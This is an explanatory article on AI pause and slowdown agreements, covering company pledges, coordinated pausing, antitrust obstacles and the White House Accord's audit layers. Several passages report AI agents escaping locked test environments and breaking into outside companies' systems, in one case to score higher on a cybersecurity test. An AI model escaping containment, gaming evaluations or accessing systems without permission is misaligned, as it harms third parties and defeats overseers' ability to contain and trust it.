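# AI pause agreements: from voluntary company pledges to binding treaties

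## What a pause agreement is and how proposals differ

An AI pause agreement is an arrangement under which developers of advanced AI, or the states that govern them, temporarily stop making their models more capable. Campaigners drew wide attention to the idea in March 2023 with an open letter that asked for a six-month pause. By the end of 2026, the heads of several leading companies wanted only a slower pace, while some of their critics wanted a treaty. The term *slowdown agreement* covers any arrangement in which two or more parties halt or slow the work, whether it is binding (it creates a legal duty) or a pledge with only moral or political weight.

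These agreements concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models by running vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network while software repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its output. Training takes computing power, or *compute*, which is often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Compute is easier to measure than capability, so laws often define frontier models by the amount used to train them.

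After training a model, a company can deploy it externally, for customers to use, or internally, for its own use. Internal deployment can begin well before the public hears that the model exists.

The internal use that worries people most is automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as AI doing a substantial share of the design and training of the models that will replace it, so that each generation might build the next faster than people could. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regards it as a spectrum (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At one end, a model writes code for filtering data, which AI companies have had models do for years. At the other end, which no model has reached,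 a model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was already writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. An agreement that governed only releases to customers would not cover any of this.

### Pause, pacing and prohibition

A pause is a halt to making models more capable, either for a set time or until stated conditions hold. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technologies that could endanger humanity as a whole, proposed a timed pause in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to end AI research in general or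 take existing products off the market.

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a conditional pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers pause related work once they are notified. Researchers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place. Work resumes only when it meets defined safety thresholds, so the length of the pause isn't fixed in advance.

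Pacing means slowing the rate at which models become more capable, without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take enough time to align their models (make them behave as their developers intend) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. He says explicitly that this does not mean an end to training or technical progress. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the research group AI Futures Project, favours a government-enforced limit on risk, as estimated by outside assessors, and gives the example of less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that could not meet such a limit would presumably have to stop until it could, so a strict enough pacing rule would amount to a pause for that company.

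A prohibition forbids a class of work with no date for lifting the ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research, but leave current, safe applications in use. The restrictions would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. This is formally a conditional pause, but it is a prohibition in practice because the condition is so hard to satisfy. Nobody knows whether that would take years or decades.

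The word "pause" also doesn't specify which activity stops. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, estimates that delaying one pretraining run (the first, largest phase of training) by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks his model slightly understates the delay. Even so, a company could truthfully announce that it had paused training and lose almost no time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Lifland responds that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible. Their disagreement is about a much broader pause than delaying one training run.

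### From a six-month pause to "Pacing the Frontier"

OpenAI had written that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. In its 2023 letter, the institute replied that this point had come and asked for a "public and verifiable" pause. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei says he rejected the idea at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. He argues that studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

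Both explanations may be right. If weak models were the only problem, it has gone away as models have improved. But better models don't solve the lack of assurance about rivals, which the later proposals discuss at much greater length.

Anthropic discussed a pause in a June 4, 2026 post on recursive self-improvement. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quotes the company's view that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Felstead reports that the company expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier also did so in a way that outsiders could verify.

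Employees of several companies then signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of a few sentences published on July 28. They warn that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them once AI research is automated, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

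An early version of the page carried 1,171 names. By July 29 the count was 1,224, according to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included:

- from Anthropic, Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark
- from OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen
- from Google DeepMind, chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon
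- from Meta, chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours, as Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously missing.

The signatories were a small share of staff. Andrew Trask's tally on the first evening, which thezvi reproduces, found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, and employees had had little time to sign. Still, the statement is poor evidence of what the average employee thinks. It carries weight because of how senior the signatories are and because two companies endorsed it.

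The signatories also agreed on little beyond the request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The choice of "pacing" over "pause" helped both of them to sign, which thezvi considers skilful drafting. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the result "softpedaling". A drawback of the wording is that a government that accepted the request in full would still have to choose what to build.

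### Five questions to ask of any proposal

Proposals for a slowdown range from one company's promise to a treaty among states. Ordering them from voluntary to binding compares only their legal force. Readers can compare their other properties by asking five questions.

1. Whom does it bind? It may be one company, every frontier company in a country, or states that must then pass laws to bind companies of their own.
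2. What must they do? They might halt training, keep new models out of research for a waiting period, limit the share of compute that goes to research, or merely let inspectors in.
3. Who checks? A company can check itself, hire an auditor or admit a government agency. States can admit each other's inspectors or rely on intelligence.
4. Who makes the stop decision? Somebody has to decide to halt a training run, an internal use or a release, or to withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic's June post, as Felstead quotes it, asks for a credible pause to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".
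5. What follows a breach? The answer may be bad publicity, a lawsuit, a fine or sanctions, or simply that the other parties stop keeping their side.

An agreement's legal force does not determine how strictly it is checked or enforced. A company controls its own offices, computers and records, so it can make a voluntary pledge and immediately let inspectors see nearly everything, without asking a legislature. States that sign a treaty take on a legal duty, but no higher authority enforces it, and the treaty includes inspections and penalties only if they agree to them. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has bound its parties since 1975 but provides for no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five members hold vetoes. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years while it was a party.

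Private contracts also don't fit on a line from voluntary pledges to binding treaties. In one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which Felstead discusses, each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The labs would then have a legal duty that no government had imposed.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during testing. He believes that even one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

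His plan has three steps, which he calls embedded evaluators, democratic coordination and global coordination. He says they need not come strictly in order. The table gives the answers that follow from his outline, or the possibilities where the outline leaves a choice open.

| | Embedded evaluators | Democratic coordination | Global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anthropic, by its own promise; other companies if they volunteer or governments require it | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Democratic and authoritarian governments |
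| What must they do? | Give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access | Keep common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Keep whatever they can agree on, perhaps starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Who checks? | The evaluators | The same evaluators, with or without a government agency | Open; Amodei stresses the difficulty |
| Who makes the stop decision? | The company | The companies together, or a government | Each government, unless they create a joint body |
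| What follows a breach? | The evaluators can publish what they find | Publicity, or penalties if a law backs the limits | Whatever the parties write in, and otherwise the collapse of the deal |

Embedded evaluators do not slow AI development by themselves, but Amodei values them because they would let outsiders verify any later promise to go slower. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, under the pledge, evaluators get the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and may publish without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would do the same, as quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

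The pledge is much weaker on the last two questions. Amodei likens the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them to, under threat of heavy fines, and that such monitoring fails without that force. He also expects evaluators who earn a fraction of an Anthropic salary to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. That is a forecast, and better pay or a ban on such moves might address it. His objection about legal force is harder to answer, since a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Amodei partly concedes this when he calls on governments to require the same access at the other frontier companies.

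Democratic coordination adds a limit on speed to the plan, but it also raises a legal obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which judges ordinarily condemn without hearing the justification. The firm commitments, verification and consequences for defectors that would make a pause work would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed. A law that obliged developers to stop at stated thresholds would largely remove the problem, because developers would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring. A voluntary agreement among companies may therefore be legally riskier than a compulsory rule with the same content. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government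 support. The legislation he outlined in November was a step toward that support.

Global coordination would include the most powerful parties, but it might begin with the lightest duties. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, for example, would be worth having but would not delay any training runs. Amodei asks only that democratic governments attempt coordination "to the extent this is possible", and in November he supported both talks with China and continued controls on exports to it. How much these limits matter depends on how long a slowdown needs to last. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei suggests, companies in democratic countries might be able to slow down for that long by giving up part of their lead. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, an agreement between the two countries is probably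 indispensable.

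## The case for companies slowing down by their own agreement

The few companies that train frontier models could slow down next week if they chose to, whereas a law or treaty needs the consent of many people. On September 12, 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). These four men's companies train most of the leading American models.

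An agreement among a few companies is easier to reach and more likely to last than one among many. If, for illustration, each company had an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, four companies would all keep the agreement about 66% of the time, and twenty companies about 12% of the time.

Companies also know their own models best and see the failures first. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A regulator could hardly have moved as fast, because it would first have had to learn of the incident, probably from OpenAI.

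Altman's halt involved one company. A slowdown agreed among several companies could achieve much more, but each company would have to trust the others to keep their side, and the agreement itself may be illegal in the United States.

### Acting alone

Anthropic took the clearest unilateral steps so far in late 2026. In an essay on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and protect its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if needed. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety-related projects, according to Rojas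 (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Customers can still use the current models.

Anthropic's other step is to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a small first step toward the legal speed limit he wants on recursive self-improvement.

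Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" compared with the gap between American frontier companies, which is rarely more than a few months. Lifland estimates that a similar delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Both could be right, in which case the delay would use up a good part of any lead Anthropic has while giving the world very little extra time. The better argument for the delay is what Anthropic does with the six weeks, since secure model weights would be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived on schedule.

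The waiting period is also modest. If a company trained a frontier-advancing model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 12%. The real figure would be lower because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Anthropic itself judges which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities.

Amodei hopes one company's restraint will spread through a "race to the top," in which a company adopts a responsible practice, benefits from it, and so induces its competitors to do the same. Much of the pressure comes from recruitment. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He admits the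 strategy involves a tension, because being ahead gives a company more influence over its competitors but also speeds up the whole field.

The evidence for the race to the top is mostly Amodei's own account, although OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators also supports it. The same competition seems much less likely to make companies slow down. A company loses more of its market position by delaying a model than by letting evaluators in, and recruits who like a careful employer may still avoid one that is falling behind. The day after Amodei's essay, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would slow down too. A matching delay at OpenAI or Google would be far better evidence for Amodei's theory than another promise of access.

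Anthropic had itself written, in the June post on recursive self-improvement that Felstead quotes, that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks. It also warned that everyone might be less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. These are good objections to a long pause by one company, but they matter less for a delay of a few weeks by a company that can absorb it.

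### What company policies have promised about pausing

Well before 2026, companies were making conditional promises to stop. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that OpenAI never defined such a project. OpenAI suggested only that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. These terms were too loose for anyone to show that the company had broken its promise.

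Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set security and deployment measures for each level. Anthropic promised to test for warning signs every time the effective compute used in training grew fourfold. If it became able to build more powerful models before it could meet the next level's safety measures, it would pause training, delay deployment or both. This commitment applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

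In the October 2024 version, Anthropic kept the basic promise but added a qualification. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that its contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

The third version, of February 2026, went further by making delay depend on Anthropic's lead, whereas the company had earlier promised to stop whatever its rivals did. If Anthropic is significantly ahead, it is to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it uses up its lead before then, it no longer has to wait.

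OpenAI moved in the same direction. In its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, it pledged not to further develop any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

The companies rewrote their promises without needing anyone else's consent, as their models were approaching the capabilities that the promises concerned. These changes can be defended, because if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the world may be no safer, and a policy that ignores this could do harm. But when a company can amend its own pause commitment, the commitment is good evidence of what the company currently intends and much weaker evidence of what it will do under pressure, which is when a pause would matter.

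### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 to tie one company's pause to everyone else's. As Felstead sets out, a developer whose model fails its tests for dangerous capabilities stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research. Other developers, once they learn of the failure, do the same with their own similar models and research. They all resume only when precautions are in place and the work meets the safety thresholds.

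The duty on other developers is important because, without it, the company that tested most honestly would be at a disadvantage, having to stop while its competitors caught up. The duty keeps a company that reports a failure from falling behind, so it has less reason to choose easy tests. However, a company may have to stop work because of another company's model. Developers would also need to agree on what makes two models "similar". A broad definition could halt most of the industry over one bad result, while a narrow one would let competitors carry on with almost the same work.

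Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes developers pause. Under voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and face only public pressure. Under a pausing agreement, they sign a contract with each other to commission outside tests, report failures and pause. In the mutual-auditor version, each developer instead signs its own contract with one shared auditor. In the last version, a law or regulation requires the pause.

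Public pressure can be applied immediately, but it was too weak in 2023, when no lab paused in response to the open letter. The two contractual versions are more interesting because they would create a legal duty without waiting for legislation.

### Why pledges unravel

A two-company game shows why the legal duty might matter. The illustrative numbers measure how much each company values an outcome, with A's payoff listed first.

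| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies prefer slowing together (3 each) to racing together (2 each). But if B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing, and if B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so they both race and get 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios also uses to describe the labs' position. It can arise even if neither company is malicious or doubts that AI is dangerous.

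Now suppose both companies have pledged to slow, and a company that races anyway faces a fine. If *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the size of the fine, the expected penalty is *pF*. Racing against a company that slows is then worth 4 − *pF*. When *pF* exceeds 1, this is less than the 3 from slowing, so neither company gains by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. Racing against a company that races is worth 2 − *pF*. This is less than the 0 from slowing only when *pF* exceeds 2, and each company then does best by slowing whatever its rival does.

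Between 1 and 2, each company wants to slow down if the other does and race if the other races. The agreement therefore depends on trust, and a rumour of cheating could be enough to end it. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if others verifiably did the same would be a sensible policy for a company in this range.

Detection and punishment can partly substitute for each other. If outsiders catch one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 4 before mutual slowing holds, and 8 before slowing is a company's best choice whatever the others do. If they catch every breach, fines above 1 and 2 are enough. In Amodei's race to the top, recruits and customers also reward a company for slowing. If that reward is worth *r*, the two conditions become *r* + *pF* > 1 and *r* + *pF* > 2, where *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the fine. Reputation can therefore replace some of the fine, but a company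 that would gain a great deal by racing alone needs a very large reward for holding back.

Companies that face the same choice repeatedly might manage without fines. Suppose each of two companies slows down until the other races, and then races forever. A company that cheats gets 4 in that round and 2 in every later one, instead of 3 in every round. It does better by not cheating if it values each round more than half as much as the one before. Many informal understandings between businesses survive this way. The arrangement fails if nobody notices the cheating, or if cheating gives one company a lead that nobody could ever close, as automated AI research might.

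The game leaves out any third company. In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "certainly wants no part" of a joint slowdown. The companies that joined would slow down while a well-funded competitor did not, which would give each of them more reason to leave.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have made a voluntary pause work at least once. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other prominent biologists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.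 Several signatories were doing leading work in the field themselves.

Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety measures that were stricter for riskier experiments. They continued to put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976.

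The sequence is close to what Alaga and Schuett propose: experts identify a danger, everyone stops the relevant work, and the work resumes once precautions exist. It shows that a small expert community can stop quickly without a law, even when some members would gain by carrying on.

The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The pause covered narrow categories of experiment and lasted only months before Asilomar. Most of the researchers worked at universities, where a cheater might have published first but could not have captured a huge market. Genentech, the first big company to grow out of the new technique, was not founded until 1976. The National Institutes of Health also paid for much of the American research, so a scientist who ignored the letter would have risked future grants. Racing alone was therefore worth little more than slowing together, and it carried a possible penalty.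 Frontier AI companies have much more to gain by racing, and they have no common funder that can cut them off.

Scientific openness also had limits. The Soviet Union was building up its secret biological weapons programme in the same years, and a letter in *Science* could not restrain it. Berg and his colleagues also did not have to worry about competition law, because they were not rival firms agreeing to withhold products from customers.

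### The antitrust problem

US courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But a court could treat a joint pause as illegal *per se*, like an agreement to fix prices or divide markets, without weighing its benefits and harms.

Other joint safety limits run the same risk. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a court might see an agreement to delay releases or cap capabilities as a restriction of output. If companies agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, that could be price fixing, even if they meant to spend the money on safety research. Joint testing is much safer legally. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from testing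 unreleased models, which would have been more useful.

The legal risk of coordinated pausing rises with the strength of the promise. Voluntary pausing carries little risk if each company decides alone, because there is no agreement to challenge. A pausing agreement carries the most risk, since competitors promise each other in writing to stop. The mutual auditor falls in between. One company's failed test still stops another company's work, but the companies' lawyers could argue for the rule of reason because an independent auditor would run objective tests. Companies can therefore safely adopt the least binding arrangements on their own, but need the government's help with the others.

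A court might strike down a joint pause even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. Still, a company's lawyers would have to warn of years of litigation and damages of three times the actual loss.

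The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Huamani reports their claim that the companies reached an illegal deal largely on September 12, when Amodei published the essay and his rivals publicly agreed with him, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down on its own. Their case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. Courts have refused to treat companies as conspirators merely because they act alike and expect each other to do so, so the plaintiffs must show that an essay and some approving replies amount to more than that. A signed agreement to pause would settle that question in their favour.

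Amodei wrote in September that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies, "or at least" enabled them, even if it didn't take part. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they can slow down together.

Critics doubt the companies' motive for seeking immunity from the rules on collusion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and instead proposes a structure for safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout adds that the companies also want a regulator of their own and freedom from state laws. She thinks all three requests would separate AI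 regulation from ordinary law.

The suspicion is reasonable, because established companies benefit if they can agree to compete less while new rules make it harder for others to enter. But a self-interested request can still have merit, depending on what the exemption would cover. A cartel would gain much more from permission to agree on the general pace of development than from permission to pause after an independent auditor finds a dangerous capability.

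The Trump administration has been unsympathetic so far. On September 15, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulation. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration has also called the companies' bid "moat-digging", Law360 reports. A top US official was more open-minded, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). The administration has preferred that companies make voluntary commitments directly to the government, through the White House Accord.

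Congress has considered narrower protections. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed in July would protect companies that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). That would help one company warn another about a dangerous capability, as coordinated pausing requires, but it would not protect them if they both stopped work.

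Congress could go further without creating a general antitrust exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research projects some protection. It requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, if they are temporary, transparent and open to review. The amendment would suit the mutual-auditor scheme well, though he thinks gridlock makes any legislation difficult.

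The agencies could act sooner by issuing guidance. In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may accept clearer guidance even though he is suspicious of an exemption. On February 23, 2026, the two agencies asked for public comment on new guidance. In its comment, the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that collaboration in fields such as AI can promote competition.

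Guidance has considerable support among specialists. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about joint AI slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, and one warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel, but the answers hardly favour the biggest AI companies. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

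The most practical step for companies that want to pause together is probably to ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it says how it would apply antitrust law to a specific proposal. They could submit a mutual-auditor contract with defined tests, a time limit on each pause and a ban on discussing prices or release dates. If the department objected, the companies would at least learn which terms were the problem. A favourable answer would make a case by the federal government unlikely, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

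## The case for pledges backed by governments

A government can help companies make commitments without passing a law. It can bring them together, record their promises and later ask about their progress. The result is *soft law*, which sets expectations for conduct but carries no legal penalty. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* explains that officials and companies can draft soft law quickly and revise it easily, and that companies that help write the rules have less reason to fight them. A legislature can later turn the rules that work into ordinary law.

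Governments and companies can agree on pledges quickly. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, 17 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Congress very rarely legislates that quickly. In December, officials and the companies added deadlines at a single meeting.

Governments can also bring in companies that would refuse a competitor's invitation. SpaceX was missing from the July statement on pacing, and Zuckerberg does not want to take part in a joint slowdown, yet Musk and Zuckerberg both signed the Accord. The administration influences export licences and federal contracts, so companies have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. It also helped that the Accord does not call for a slowdown.

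### The White House Accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, and that on the day of the Accord he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. Despite its title, then, the Accord is not specifically about AI that far surpasses people. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

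Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
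3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers, receives reports from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Monitoring during training is a strength because several of the recent accidents happened before release, while companies were testing their models. An agreement that covered only released models would not have applied to them. Anthropic, for example, has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

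However, nothing in the Accord slows AI development. It doesn't limit compute, impose a waiting period or name a capability at which training must stop. A company that finds a problem should fix it, but can keep training in the meantime. A company could run all four layers faithfully and still build a very dangerous model, because the Accord doesn't define how much risk is too much.

The closest thing to a delay in federal policy is an executive order that Trump issued on June 2, 2026. It asks companies to let the government assess unreleased frontier models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The review could delay a release by a few weeks, but a company can skip it, and can use the model internally while the review is under way. The order also forbids any compulsory licensing of AI development. In a letter of September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and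 its allies urged Trump to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what the government looks for or what it does when it finds something.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that ignored it would face bad publicity and perhaps an angry president, but no fine or court order. A threat to regulate could make the pledge stronger. The Accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but Trump has resisted new safety rules, and on the day of the signing the vice president promoted working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The companies therefore have little reason to fear that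 breaking the pledge would lead to regulation.

Existing law might help a little. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. A company that advertised an audit that never took place could face a similar case, but one that hired a lenient auditor and truthfully reported the audit probably would not.

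### Deadlines and auditors

The September text had no deadlines. On December 3, members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on some. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, each company has until December 31, 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

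These deadlines are useful because outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors may also arrive a month before any standards exist to audit against.

The standards are a bigger problem. If each company writes its own, an auditor can only confirm that the company met the standards it chose. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) makes the broader complaint that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging their systems. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would make the audits easier to compare, but the companies would still write those standards.

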